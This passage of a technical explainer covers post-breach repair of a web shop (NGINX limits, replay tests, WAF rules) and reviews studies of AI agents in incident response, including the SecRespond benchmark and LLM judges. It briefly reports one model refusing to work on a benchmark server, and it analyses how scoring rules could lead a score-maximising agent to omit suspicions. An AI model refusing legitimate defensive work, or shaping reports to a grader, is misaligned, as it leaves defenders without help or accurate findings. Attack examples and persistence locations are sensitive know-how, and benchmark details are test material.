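Suppose an attacker sends 600 password guesses, one per second, to the login page with the new limit. NGINX's *Module ngx_http_limit_req_module* calls its method a "leaky bucket". NGINX keeps a counter for each address. The first request sets it to 0, and each later request that NGINX accepts adds 1. The counter falls by 1 every 12 seconds, matching the rate limit of five requests a minute. NGINX refuses any request that would push the counter above the burst setting of 5.

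If all the guesses come from one address, the first six pass, in seconds 0 to 5. The counter is then at about 4.6, and the next guess would raise it to 5.5, so NGINX refuses it. The next guess to pass arrives in second 12, and after that one passes every 12 seconds, the last of them in second 588. That makes 6 + 49 = 55 guesses, and NGINX refuses the other 545. A shorter calculation gives the same result:

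guesses allowed = rate × time + burst = 5 × 10 + 5 = 55

If the attacker spreads the guesses evenly over 200 addresses, each address sends three, 200 seconds apart. Each address's counter returns to 0 long before its next guess, so all 600 guesses pass. The limit would let these addresses make 200 × 55 = 11,000 guesses in the same ten minutes.

A limit on failed logins per account works regardless of which addresses the guesses come from. If the application allowed ten failures per account in ten minutes and all the guesses were for `mhale`, the limit would stop 590 of the 600. But the attacker could try three passwords on each of 200 accounts, and neither limit would stop that. An account limit also lets anyone lock an employee out by entering wrong passwords. NGINX can limit total requests to the login page from all addresses, but an attacker could then use up the limit and block customers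 from logging in. These weaknesses are a good reason to require a second factor, at least for staff accounts.

### Testing the changes

A repeated scan, like the one in SHIELDS, confirms that a setting has the right value. A replay test sends recorded attacks and recorded normal requests to the changed server to check whether the setting also has the right effect.

The administrator first saves the old configuration and runs `nginx -t`, which checks whether NGINX can load the new one. This catches a missing semicolon but not a wrong IP address for the office. Next, the administrator sets up a staging copy, an isolated server with the same software versions and settings but test accounts instead of customers' data.

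The attacks come first:

| Request | On 14 September | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Double-encoded request for `staff.csv` | 200, with the file | 404 with the WAF off, 403 with it on |
| Product request with `OR 1=1` | 200, ordinary product page | The same page, or 403 if CRS blocks it |
| Login as `mhale` with the correct password | 302, logged in | A request for the second factor |
| Script upload from outside the office | 200 | 403 |
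| `/media/badge.php` | 200, with the script's output | 404 |

The tester has to test each layer separately, because if the WAF stays on throughout, it will block the traversal whether or not the new PHP code works. The staging copy also needs a harmless test script at `/media/badge.php`, because otherwise the 404 may mean only that the file is missing. The access log does not contain request bodies, so the tester has to write new ones for the logins and the upload.

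Normal requests take more work to test because there are so many kinds. The tester takes a varied sample from the logs, removes known attacks, replays the rest before and after the change, and compares the status codes and response sizes. If a program replays an hour of customers' logins from one address in a minute, a rate limit will refuse most of them, even though it would have accepted the originals. The tester should keep the original intervals and addresses, or test the rate limit separately.

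A test on a small sample can miss a rule that blocks many normal requests. *WAPP* (2026), a study of a system that learns WAF rules from a site's traffic, reports that one learned rule blocked none of 15 normal comments in one test but 13 of 50 in another test on the same field. If a rule blocks none of *n* representative normal requests, the share it would block overall could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, which is 20 per cent for 15 requests. To show at the same confidence level that a rule blocks fewer than one normal request in 1,000, a tester would need to send about 3,000 requests and have none blocked.

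Next, the administrator can run the rules on the live server in detection-only mode. ModSecurity then logs the requests it would have blocked but lets them through, and NGINX has a similar dry-run setting for request limits. A trial of a week or more is useful because some legitimate activity, such as a Monday stock update, may happen only once a week. The download page needs protection sooner, so the shop can switch on rule 10001 as soon as the staging tests succeed and keep only the broad CRS rules in detection-only mode.

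Before switching on the full set of rules, the administrator decides what would justify a rollback, for example a sharp fall in successful logins. Restoring the entire old file would let `badge.php` run again. Keeping each change separate is safer because the shop can then undo a faulty login limit and still refuse uploaded scripts.

### Typical faults

The most common complaint about WAFs is that they block ordinary text. For example, an order note that reads "please select one from the blue set" contains words that also occur in database queries. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), ModSecurity with an older version of CRS, at level 1, flagged 113 of 117 attacks. It also flagged 15 of 75 ordinary requests and 45 of 57 harmless requests that resembled attacks. A shop can usually fix this by exempting one field from one rule, without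 switching the rule off everywhere. Rule 10001 could cause the same problem, because it would block a catalogue called `Spring 2027.pdf` for the space in its name.

Even after the repair, uploaded files will lose both security headers if someone adds a caching header to the `/media/` block. Klausen fixed a similar fault at Arch Linux, a free operating system, where some pages had lost a header that tells browsers to use only encrypted connections. Klausen put the header in a separate file and included it in every block that sets its own headers. Arutyunyan has since added a setting to NGINX, `add_header_inherit merge`, that also keeps the headers from the enclosing block. The default behaviour is unchanged, so older configurations still have the problem.

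A third fault appears when the shop is behind a reverse proxy. If every request reaches NGINX with the proxy's address, all customers share one login limit. If 30 of them tried to log in every minute, NGINX would soon refuse about 25 a minute, and an attacker could easily use up the remaining five. The administrator therefore has to restore the visitors' addresses before setting the limit.

Limits can also be stricter than they look, because NGINX measures them in milliseconds. In *ngx_http_limit_req_module documentation should specify rate_limit work on millisecond basis*, an NGINX user, alexgarel, describes testing a limit of 6,000 requests a minute with a burst of 100 in dry-run mode, which doesn't block visitors. NGINX would have rejected a client that made only 154 requests. It enforces 6,000 requests a minute as one every 10 milliseconds, so a page that loads many images at once can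 exceed the limit.

### Rules written by language models

Language models can write rules that catch most of the attacks in a test, but the number of normal requests they block varies widely:

| Study | Rules and test | Attacks caught | Normal requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babaey and Ravindran (2025), in *GenXSS* | 15 ModSecurity rules for script injection | 150 of 174 | 0 of 800 |
| Li, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *GRIDAI* | 27 Suricata rules for web attacks | 206 of 216 | 0 of over 18,000 |
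| *WAPP* | Rule for a search field | 10 of 10 | 0 of 50 |
| *WAPP* | Rule for a comment field | 8 of 10 | 13 of 50 |
| *WAPP* | Rule for an item number | 6 of 10 | 0 of 50 |

Babaey and Ravindran studied cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a site deliver a malicious script to other visitors' browsers. They collected 174 attacks that had got past CRS, grouped similar ones and had GPT-4o write rules for each group. The rules had a success rate of 86 per cent, but they were tested on the same 174 attacks, so the result does not show how well they would block new ones.

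The GRIDAI test used separate attacks, and its rules raise alerts instead of blocking requests. When a new attack resembles an old one, an agent revises the existing rule, and software checks that the revised rule still catches both attacks. Without the software checks, only 86 per cent of the rules were valid and detection fell from 95.4 to 72.2 per cent. Without the revisions, the agents wrote 73 rules instead of 27, and 1.4 per cent of normal samples set off false alarms. But Li and colleagues had selected the attacks with an existing set of rules, so those rules caught all 216. The test therefore shows that the agents can nearly match the existing rules, but it doesn't show whether they can catch attacks those rules miss.

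In *WAPP*, the model's rules describe what a field should contain, as rule 10001 does. This works well for a search box or a user name, but comments contain so much punctuation that attacks and normal text overlap. A statistical program given the same information blocked all ten attacks on the comment field, but also 39 of 50 normal comments. It blocked 38 of 50 normal user names, while the model's rules blocked none. The researchers chose the statistical program as their default because it cost nothing to run and stopped about as many attacks. The model's rules would be the better choice for a shop that depends on customers logging in.

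Learning rules from recent traffic is risky after a break-in, because that traffic includes the attacker's successful requests. In *WAPP*, a rule for a user-name field learned from clean data blocked all ten attacks. When 0.5 per cent of the data was malicious, the resulting rule let through half of the attacks on average. Filtering the data first restored the protection, but the new rule also blocked 12 of 15 normal user names.

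*RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from everyday use. It describes a system at Amazon Web Services that writes detection rules for newly published flaws. For each flaw, a model writes five candidate rules and can revise each up to five times. A rule must first correctly classify at least eight of ten invented requests, seven malicious and three harmless. This test is weak because a rule can pass even if it flags two of the three harmless requests. An LLM judge then looks for faults, software checks many of the rules against real traffic, and a security engineer makes the final decision.

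In an experiment on 50 flaws, adding the judge's criticism reduced the number of rules with false positives by 67 per cent without reducing the number of good rules. When asked how confident they were in a rule as they wrote it, the models always answered between 0.7 and 0.9, whether or not the rule was good. Asking a model to find problems worked better than asking whether the rule was correct. Garg and colleagues do not report how many attacks and normal requests the finished rules caught.

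Model-written rules can also be too narrow. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) compared a model's rules for detecting malicious email with those written by experts. The model's rules raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer attacks. The comparison was uneven because the model wrote each rule from a single message, while the experts had seen many.

A network firewall rule can also be valid and still allow far too much. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes a system that writes firewall rules from plain requests, such as letting the personnel department reach the payroll service. It proposes checking the output for dangerous rules, such as one that lets any machine connect to any other. *REFN* (2025) trains models to write network filters as virtual patches and tests each filter on both attack and harmless traffic before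 using it. In *On Automating Security Policies with Contemporary LLMs* (2025), Fernández Saura, Jayaram and colleagues had models turn written security policies into Windows commands. Giving the models relevant documentation raised F1 by about 22 percentage points, but the test had only 14 tasks and compared the commands with an answer key instead of running them against an attack.

None of these studies had a model write a complete web-server configuration and then measured how many attacks and normal requests it blocked. The closest evidence is on infrastructure code, which sets up servers and networks automatically. In *Compared to What?* (2026), code from each of the 12 model set-ups had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many security findings as human-written code of similar size. An agent repairing the shop's server should therefore make small changes to the existing file that a person can read and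 test individually, instead of writing a new file.

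## Producing a complete repair plan

The corrected settings and the new PHP code stop an attacker from breaking into the shop the same way again. They don't remove anything the first attacker left on the server or change any password the attacker may have copied. A remediation plan has to do both and include checks that each step worked.

### What the shop's plan has to contain

The attacker called `badge.php` once, and the access log does not record what command the script ran. The plan therefore has to cover anything the script could have done.

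| Part of the plan | At the shop | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Copy the disk and logs before changing anything | The hashes of the copies match the originals |
| Remove persistence mechanisms | Move `badge.php` off the server; search the whole machine for new accounts, keys, tasks and services | A comparison with a clean backup shows no unexplained differences |
| Replace exposed credentials | Change the password for `mhale`, end all sessions, and replace the database password | The old passwords and sessions no longer work |
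| Block outbound channels | Let the server connect only to addresses it needs, such as the payment provider's | A test connection to any other address fails |
| Close the entry point | Install the new PHP code and NGINX settings; require a second factor | The replay test blocks the recorded attacks |
| Keep the shop running | Restart the services in a planned order | A test customer can place an order, and an employee can upload a photograph |

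Persistence is the hardest part because Linux has many places for it. An attacker can add a scheduled task, a system service, a command that runs at every login, or an SSH key, which allows remote login without a password. Moving `badge.php` would remove none of these. Rebuilding the server from a clean backup would remove them all, including any that the search missed, but it would bring back the old download page and settings. The administrator would have to repair those before reconnecting the server.

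The script could read whatever the shop's application could read, including its database password. The shop should disable the `mhale` account and isolate the server at once, but replace the database password only after removing the attacker's access. Otherwise the attacker could read the new password from the same file.

The outbound block limits the damage from anything the search missed. Malware often connects to an outside server to receive commands or send stolen data, and a firewall that refuses those connections can make a remaining backdoor much less useful to the attacker.

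### Ten compromised servers

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tests investigation, configuration audit and repair planning together. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gave 23 models the disks of ten compromised cloud servers. All the models used the same harness, OpenCode.

For each server, the agent receives a read-only copy of the disk and three lists from a security product: alerts, known software flaws and configuration problems. Some of these lists are empty. The agent writes a progress file, a remediation plan, and separate reports on the intrusion, the flaws and the configuration. Alibaba-NLP, which publishes the data, requires the agent to run on a separate analysis machine, so it can't change the compromised server or observe the programs running on it.

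Wang and colleagues attacked each server over a network, using real flaws or weak settings, so the traces on the disk are the ones the attack itself left. Eight of the servers run Linux and two run Windows. The researchers got in through guessed passwords, exposed services, known software flaws and, in one case, a malicious software package. To make the selection realistic, they first analysed the alerts, flaws and settings of 372 cloud servers that real attackers had compromised.

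Only 30 to 40 per cent of the attacker's actions on each server set off an alert. The rest left changed files or settings that the agent has to find for itself. All eight Linux attacks install a cryptocurrency miner, which limits the realism. A miner uses a lot of processor time and contacts outside servers, so a security product has more to detect than it would if an attacker quietly copied a customer database.

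### Three points for detection, two for planning

Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, each covering one item such as a malicious file, a weak setting or a repair that needs testing. Most checkpoints have two separate scores:

detection score = (discovery + evidence + attribution) / 3

planning score = (correctness + completeness) / 2

Each item in brackets is worth 0 or 1. The agent earns the discovery point for reporting the problem, the evidence point for citing something specific such as a file path, and the attribution point for linking the problem to the right cause. A plan earns the correctness point if the repair is technically sound, and the completeness point only if it also covers verification, special cases and side effects.

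Suppose `badge.php` were a checkpoint. An agent that reported the file, gave its path and traced it to the login as `mhale` would score 3/3 on detection. It would score 2/3 if it blamed the failed database injection instead of the login. A plan that included removing the file but no check afterwards would score 1/2.

Some mistakes carry heavier penalties. If an agent invents a file or a flaw, its detection score for that checkpoint is 0. If it recommends, without warning of the risk, a step that could destroy data or interrupt the service, its planning score is 0.

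Three LLM judges score every report, and they gave identical scores on about three-quarters of the checkpoints. The researchers average the judges' scores for each checkpoint, then average across the checkpoints for each server, and then across servers. Some checkpoints count towards only one score. Reconstructing the timeline, for example, has no planning score because there is nothing to repair.

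### What the models found and what they planned to fix

| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% |

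Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest averages, though they cover only nine servers because it refused to work on the tenth. No model earned full marks on any server, and all 23 scored higher on detection than on planning. The test did not include Claude Opus 4.8 or the GPT-5.6 models, which did very well in the guided Splunk competition.

The scoring rule helps to explain the gap. An agent that proposed a correct repair for every problem but never included a check would score 50 per cent on planning. GPT-5.5 averaged 36.0 per cent, or 0.72 of the two available points, so it earned the correctness point on at most 72 per cent of the problems. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.31 points, of which at most one could come from correctness, so it earned the completeness point on at least 31 per cent of the problems.

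A model can also score well on detection but poorly on planning. On a server running a version of the Java logging library Log4j with a well-known flaw, GPT-5.5 scored 96.5 per cent on detection, the highest detection score on any server, but only 33.3 per cent on planning. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to incomplete repairs, not wrong ones. Typically, a plan stopped the malicious program and deleted its file but did not replace the stolen passwords, block the outbound connection or test the website afterwards.

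Leaving out some of these checks could have caused an outage. On a server running Jenkins, a program that automates software builds, anyone could act as an administrator without logging in. Most plans rightly removed this access, but few included a warning that legitimate programs might also depend on it and stop working. On another server, almost no plan included a check that the company's own application still ran after the clean-up.

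### Configuration, persistence and the fixed-rule scanner

The researchers also sorted the checkpoints into five areas. Each pair in this table gives the detection score followed by the planning score, and the second column shows the average of the 23 models. The rule-based scanner does not write plans.

| Area | All models | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files, programs and addresses | 75.4 / 46.7 | 85.4 / 61.9 | 78.4 / 31.1 | 43.6 |
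| Persistence mechanisms | 58.8 / 36.7 | 67.8 / 48.7 | 71.3 / 28.8 | 2.1 |
| Configuration risks | 69.1 / 55.3 | 80.8 / 74.8 | 63.6 / 46.8 | 20.7 |
| Software flaws | 63.3 / 50.7 | 76.2 / 72.6 | 61.5 / 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Investigation and response quality | 59.9 / 31.8 | 73.6 / 53.6 | 61.4 / 24.4 | – |

The repair plans were best for configuration risks, which often have standard fixes, such as switching off remote login for the administrator account. These risks were also easier to detect on six of the ten servers, where the security product had already listed some of them for the agent.

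Persistence mechanisms had the lowest detection scores because many of them do nothing visible until someone logs in or the machine restarts. One attacker had installed both a scheduled task and a command in `.bashrc`, a file that the command shell runs when it starts. All 23 models earned full marks for detecting the task, which had set off an alert. The `.bashrc` command had set off no alert, and 15 of the models scored zero for detecting it. To find it, the agent had to check the usual hiding places one by one instead of following the alerts.

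GPT-5.5 detected slightly more of the persistence mechanisms than Claude Opus 4.7 but scored far lower on plans to remove them. A defender could therefore have GPT-5.5 search the server and Claude Opus 4.7 write the plan, though the researchers did not test this combination.

The low planning scores for investigation and response quality come largely from checkpoints about verifying repairs. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 50 per cent on planning in this area.

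The scanner is a commercial product that compares files with known malware, software versions with known flaws, and settings with a list of rules. It found almost none of the persistence mechanisms. Its score may be lower partly because one detection point in three is for linking a problem to its cause, which the scanner doesn't attempt. It still outscored four of the 23 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on software flaws, so an agent could benefit from seeing its results.

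### A website with traces outside its own folder

One server ran a website built with Next.js, a web application framework. A known flaw let the attacker run code by sending the site specially prepared data. The attacker installed a web shell and then exploited a faulty backup program to gain full administrator rights. With those rights, the attacker installed a miner and several persistence mechanisms and copied the database.

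The security product raised six alerts. They covered the miner and its outbound connection, an unusual program started by the website, the web shell, a scheduled task and a system service. The list of known flaws was empty, so the agent had to identify the vulnerable version of Next.js from the application's files. Four other traces had no alert:

| Trace | If the plan leaves it in place |
|---|---|
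| A library listed in `/etc/ld.so.preload` | Linux loads the attacker's code into almost every program it starts |
| A script in `/etc/profile.d` | The attacker's commands run when users log in |
| An extra SSH key for the administrator account | The attacker can log in again without a password |
| A copy of the database in `/tmp` | Stolen customer data remains on the disk, where another intruder could find it |

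Most models missed these traces, which were all outside the web application's folder. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the few that found them. GLM-5.1 had the best detection score on this server, 93.1 per cent, but its planning score was 61.9 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 58.5 per cent for detection and 40.4 per cent for planning.

The typical plan upgraded Next.js and removed the miner, but few plans proposed repeating the attack to confirm that the upgraded site would reject it. The typical plan also did not replace all the exposed passwords and keys, so the attacker could have returned with the SSH key even if the upgrade worked. An agent could make the same mistake at the shop if it examined only the PHP code and the `/media/` folder.

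The test was easier than a live investigation in one way. Attackers use code like the preloaded library to hide files and programs from anyone who inspects the running machine, but the agent read a copy of the disk on another machine, where the library was not running.

### Written routines from experienced responders

Many of the failures were lapses in procedure, such as not searching the whole disk or not testing a repair. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote down the routines of a professional incident-response team and gave them to four models. The instructions explained how to search a server and organise repairs, and included templates for the reports and the plan. File names, flaws and answers from the ten cases were left out of the instructions.

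With the routines, Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms rose from 68 to 88 per cent, and its planning score for them rose from 49 to 75 per cent. On one server, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26 to 83 per cent and GPT-5.4 Pro's rose by 52 percentage points. The models that had planned poorly before gained the most, which suggests that they could write a fuller plan but did not do so unprompted.

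Some of the gain may come from plans that fit the scoring better. Half of each planning score depends on checks and side effects, so a template that includes them can raise the score even if the repairs stay the same. These additions would still be useful to a defender. The rise in Claude's detection score is stronger evidence of a better investigation, because a template alone cannot reveal a hidden file.

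The routines also lowered GLM-5.1's detection score by 12 points on one server and 11 on another. The attacks on both servers left kinds of traces that the instructions did not list, and the researchers suspect that the model stopped searching when it reached the end of the list. A routine for the shop could reduce this risk by ending with an open task, such as explaining every file that has changed since the last clean backup.

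No agent carried out its plan in any of these experiments. The judges scored written text, so a command with a wrong path could earn full marks if they overlooked the mistake. SHIELDS, which repairs Linux settings and scans them again, provides better evidence that its repairs take effect, but it covers only configuration. In the two Windows cases, the instructions require the agent to write as if a second agent, which the experiment did not include, will run every command on a live server. Each step must have a risk category and a label showing whether it can run automatically, needs approval or must not run.

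### Simulating the recovery before choosing a step

In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu describe a method that compares several possible next steps and simulates where each would lead, whereas a general-purpose model usually writes a plan in one go. The method uses a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the full model's size.

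The method has three parts. The first is fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on examples of a particular task. The researchers recorded attacks on a test network of 64 machines and turned the records into 500 examples. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 write more, for a total of 68,000. The second is retrieval, in which software takes identifiers such as CVE numbers from the logs and looks up current information about them.

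The third part is planning. The model tracks six stages of recovery: containing the attack, assessing its extent, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, hardening the system and restoring the service. Each stage goes from 0 (not started) to 1 (complete). The aim is to complete all six in the shortest time:

recovery time = sum of the times taken by all the actions in the plan

In one of the researchers' examples, the work takes 151 minutes: 1 for containment and assessment, 120 for copying the evidence, 25 for removing the attacker and hardening, and 5 for restoring the service.

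The model proposes three candidate actions and simulates three complete recoveries for each. The software averages each candidate's three simulated recovery times and picks the candidate with the lowest average. Suppose two of the candidates at the shop are isolating the server, with simulated times of 5, 6 and 7, and blocking the attacker's address, with times of 7, 7 and 8. Their averages are 6 and 7.3, so the software chooses isolation if the third candidate's average is higher than 6. It then repeats the process for the next action.

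Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it brings the system no closer to recovery. If each of *N* candidate actions has a probability *h* of being hallucinated, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are hallucinated is *h*^*N*. With *h* = 0.4 and three candidates, this is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. Adding candidates lowers this probability but takes more computing time.

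At least one useful candidate is not enough, because the software also has to recognise it. The researchers prove that it will do so if there are enough simulations and

*δ* > 2*ηJ*(*J′* + 1)

Here *δ* is the smallest amount by which a useful action shortens the expected recovery, and *η* is the largest error in the model's predictions of an action's effects, on a scale from 0 to 2. *J* and *J′* are the longest expected recovery times in reality and in the simulation. If *J* and *J′* are both 13 steps and a useful action saves at least one step, *η* must be below 1/(2 × 13 × 14), or about 0.003. Few models are likely to be that accurate in predicting the effects of a repair. The method can still work when the condition fails, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

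### Revising the plan as alerts arrive

The simulations can mislead the model if it has misunderstood the attack. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, AAAI symposium, 2026) describes an agent that tries to correct such misunderstandings during the recovery. The agent guesses the attacker's tactics and predicts the next alert. If the actual alert differs substantially, GPT-5.2 suggests a different guess, and the agent replans the remaining steps.

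At the shop, for example, an agent might assume the attacker only wanted the staff list. If the firewall then reported the server trying to contact an unfamiliar address, the agent would have reason to suspect a backdoor and add a wider search to the plan.

Both groups used recorded incidents from the same four public datasets. They measured recovery time in steps instead of minutes. A normal action counted as one step, and an action that included unnecessary work counted as two.

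| Method | Average recovery time | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 10.3 | 3% |
| Hammar and colleagues | 13.46 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 17.09 | 4.5% |
| o3 | 17.28 | 4.2% |

The NDSS paper reports a recovery up to 22 per cent shorter than with larger models. That figure is for the comparison with o3. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the larger models, the reduction is 17 per cent. Without planning, the small model's average rose to 20.87, worse than any of the larger models. Without fine-tuning it rose to 25.68, and without retrieval only to 14.68. The larger models did not have the same planning procedure, so the comparison doesn't show that a small specialised model is better than a large one with equal help.

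Fine-tuning may also have taught the model to write in the style of the answer key. Before fine-tuning, the model chose the right type of action almost every time, with an F1 of 0.93, but its actions matched the reference answers in only 16 per cent of cases. Afterwards, F1 rose to 0.97 and the match rate to 89 per cent. Hammar and colleagues conclude that the main benefit was closer agreement with the style of the training data.

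The symposium paper reports a 23 per cent improvement over "frontier LLMs", but that figure matches its improvement over the NDSS method. The improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro is 36 per cent. The scores for the other methods are identical to those in the NDSS paper, so Gao and colleagues appear to have reused them. They had GPT-5.2 decide which of their own agent's actions were unnecessary. If the earlier study judged this differently, some of the improvement could come from that difference.

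Revising the guess about the attack contributed modestly to the result, since the average without it was 12.62. However, the incidents were recordings, so their alerts could not change in response to the agent's repairs. The agent also took about 20 minutes to produce a five-step plan, which may be acceptable while a shop is offline for a rebuild but not while ransomware is spreading.

Neither paper measures completeness the way SecRespond does, and their scoring can even discourage it. A second search for persistence mechanisms would lengthen the plan, and a judge might count it as unnecessary. The planning procedure also ends when the model predicts that all six stages are complete. On the Next.js server, a model that had missed the extra SSH key could predict that the attacker was gone, and every simulated recovery would then be based on the same mistake.

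## How to score a timeline, a report and a configuration

The results so far come from several scoring methods, and an answer that does well under one can do badly under another.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | Whether one fact, such as an account name, is right | How the agent found it; correct answers in another form |
| Keyword check | Whether certain terms appear | What the text claims about them |
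| Comparison of ordered steps or graphs | Missing, extra and misplaced steps | Whether a mistake matters for the repair |
| Test on the final state | Whether the changed server behaves as required | Anything the test does not try |
| Checklist scored by people | Meaning, valid alternatives and faulty reasoning | Anything missing from the checklist |
| Checklist scored by an LLM judge | The same, in far less time | The same, and invented evidence if the judge cannot open the logs |

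Most security tests use fixed answers because software can check them instantly. Wang and colleagues could not use them in SecRespond because its agents write open-ended reports. Fixed answers can also reward guessing. The shop's login log lists only two accounts, so an agent asked which one the attacker took over would guess correctly half the time without reading the login results.

People can judge an open-ended report, but they are slow. Scoring 23 models on SecRespond's 280 checkpoints takes 6,440 decisions. At two minutes each, one expert would need about 215 hours.

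### Scoring a timeline

Suppose an agent investigates the break-in at the shop without noticing that the login log is two hours ahead. It submits this timeline:

| Reported time | Reported action | Reference step |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Scanned for pages | 1 |
| 09:08 | Read `staff.csv` through path traversal | 2 |
| 09:15 | Tried to inject a database query and failed | 3 |
| 09:31 | Uploaded `badge.php` and called it | 6 |
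| 11:24 | Guessed passwords for `tbrandt` and `mhale` | 4 |
| 11:40 | Copied the customer database to another server | None |

The agent found five of the six reference steps. It missed step 5, the successful login as `mhale`, and invented the theft of the database.

step recall = matching steps / reference steps = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

step precision = matching steps / reported steps = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

The five matching steps form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. The agent swapped the password guesses and the upload, which are neighbours if the missing login is left out, so only that pair is in the wrong order. The pairwise order score is 9/10. Five steps in random order would score 5/10 on average.

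The timeline would mislead the shop, even though these scores look respectable. Because of the wrong order, the defender would again look for an upload page that needs no login, and with the successful login missing, they might leave the password for `mhale` unchanged. If the agent had instead swapped the path traversal and the failed injection, the order score would also have been 9/10, but the mistake would not have affected the repair.

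An evaluator can give important steps more weight. If the login and the upload are worth three points each, the file theft two and the other steps one each, the agent earns 8 of 11 points, or 0.73.

The scores also depend on what counts as a match. The password guesses match step 4 even though their time is wrong, because the agent cited the right log entries. DiagChain's software also matches steps by their evidence. If times had to be correct within five minutes, recall and precision would both fall to 4/6, but the order score would rise to 6/6 because the misplaced step would no longer count as a match. Under CyberClear's Strict measure, which stops at the first mistake, the timeline would score 3/6.

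A keyword check could give the same timeline full marks. Suppose it looks for one term per step: "scan", `staff.csv`, "inject", `tbrandt`, `mhale` and `badge.php`. The timeline contains all six, but it mentions `mhale` only because the attacker guessed a password for that account. The sentence "Nobody logged in as `mhale`" would earn the same point. Keyword checks are still useful as a quick filter, since a report that never mentions `badge.php` has almost certainly missed the script.

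### Writing a checkpoint

A checklist can ask about meaning. A checkpoint for the missing login might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The report identifies a successful login as `mhale` at 09:24:16 UTC |
| Evidence | Access-log line A11 or login-log entry L3 |
| Also accept | 11:24:16, if the report gives the correct time zone |
| Do not accept | Password guesses alone, or `mhale` in a list of affected accounts |
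| Points | 1 for the login and 1 for the evidence |

The agent's timeline gets no points for this checkpoint, although it contains the account name. The checkpoint covers a single fact, so two graders are likely to agree on it. If the checkpoint were "the report explains how the attacker got in", it would combine the stolen file, the guesses and the login, and one grader might accept a report that another would reject.

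Checkpoints for repairs should describe the result, not the method. If a checkpoint requires the plan to delete `badge.php`, a plan to rebuild the server from a clean backup fails, even though it removes the script and anything else the attacker left. The checkpoint should instead require that the script no longer exists on the live server and that investigators keep a copy. When a grader finds a correct answer missing from the checklist, the evaluator should add it and rescore every report.

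Partial credit separates findings with evidence from findings without it, but a total can hide the difference. If each step earns one point for the finding and one for the evidence, an agent that found all six steps but cited no evidence would score 6/12, and so would an agent that fully documented three steps and missed the rest. The defender could check the first report against the logs, but could not tell from the second what is missing. Publishing separate scores for findings and evidence would show the difference. Evaluators should also avoid deducting points twice for one mistake, as can happen when one checkpoint covers the login and another covers which account the attacker logged in to.

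Invented findings need a separate rule because a checklist normally contains only true ones. SecRespond's penalty applies only to the affected checkpoint, so an invented database theft that belongs to no checkpoint could cost nothing. An evaluator could instead deduct points for each invention:

score = (correct steps − *p* × invented steps) / reference steps

With a penalty *p* of 1, the agent's timeline scores 4/6, or 0.67. The size of the penalty affects what an agent should report. If it thinks a finding has probability *q* of being right, reporting it raises the expected score only when

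*q* > *p* / (1 + *p*)

A penalty of 1 makes it worth reporting findings that are more likely right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 per cent, so an agent trying to maximise its score would leave out a suspicion it considers 60 per cent likely, even though a defender would probably want to know about it. The evaluator can allow for such suspicions by not penalising possibilities that the agent clearly labels as unconfirmed. For example, the agent could write that `badge.php` may have copied the database and that the firewall logs would help settle it. The evaluator should also check an unexpected finding against the logs before calling it an invention, because the answer key may be incomplete.

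### How far to trust an LLM judge

SecRespond used Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro as judges. Each pair of judges gave identical scores on 72 to 75 per cent of the checkpoints, and the rank correlations between their scores were 0.86 to 0.87. The GPT judge was the strictest. All three were also among the models tested, but none gave noticeably higher scores to its own model family.

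Wang and colleagues then asked a security expert to grade 60 checkpoints from across the ten servers, using ten agent runs for each, without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's scores and the judges' had a correlation of 0.96 and an average difference of 0.15 points, with the judges slightly stricter. For 98 per cent of the checkpoints, the scores differed by at most one point.

The correlation and the small average difference are good evidence that the judges applied the checklist as this expert did. The 98 per cent figure is much weaker evidence, because planning scores run only from 0 to 2, and a judge that gave every plan a 1 would always be within one point of the expert's score.

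Because only one expert took part, the check does not show how closely other experts would agree with the judges or with each other. The expert and the judges also used the same checklist, so the check does not show that the checklist is complete or correct. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes agreement from correctness, in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Two AI auditors, Claude Code and Codex, agreed closely on what, if anything, was wrong with each task (kappa 0.80), but only 57 per cent of the tasks that the audit process flagged were among those the maintainers eventually repaired.

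SecRespond's instructions gave its judges the checklist and the agent's reports, but not the server's disk. The judges could notice a claim that contradicted the checklist, but they could not check whether a file the agent cited existed. At the shop, a judge with access to the logs could search them for the supposed database theft and find no entry supporting it.

### Rewarding more than the alert

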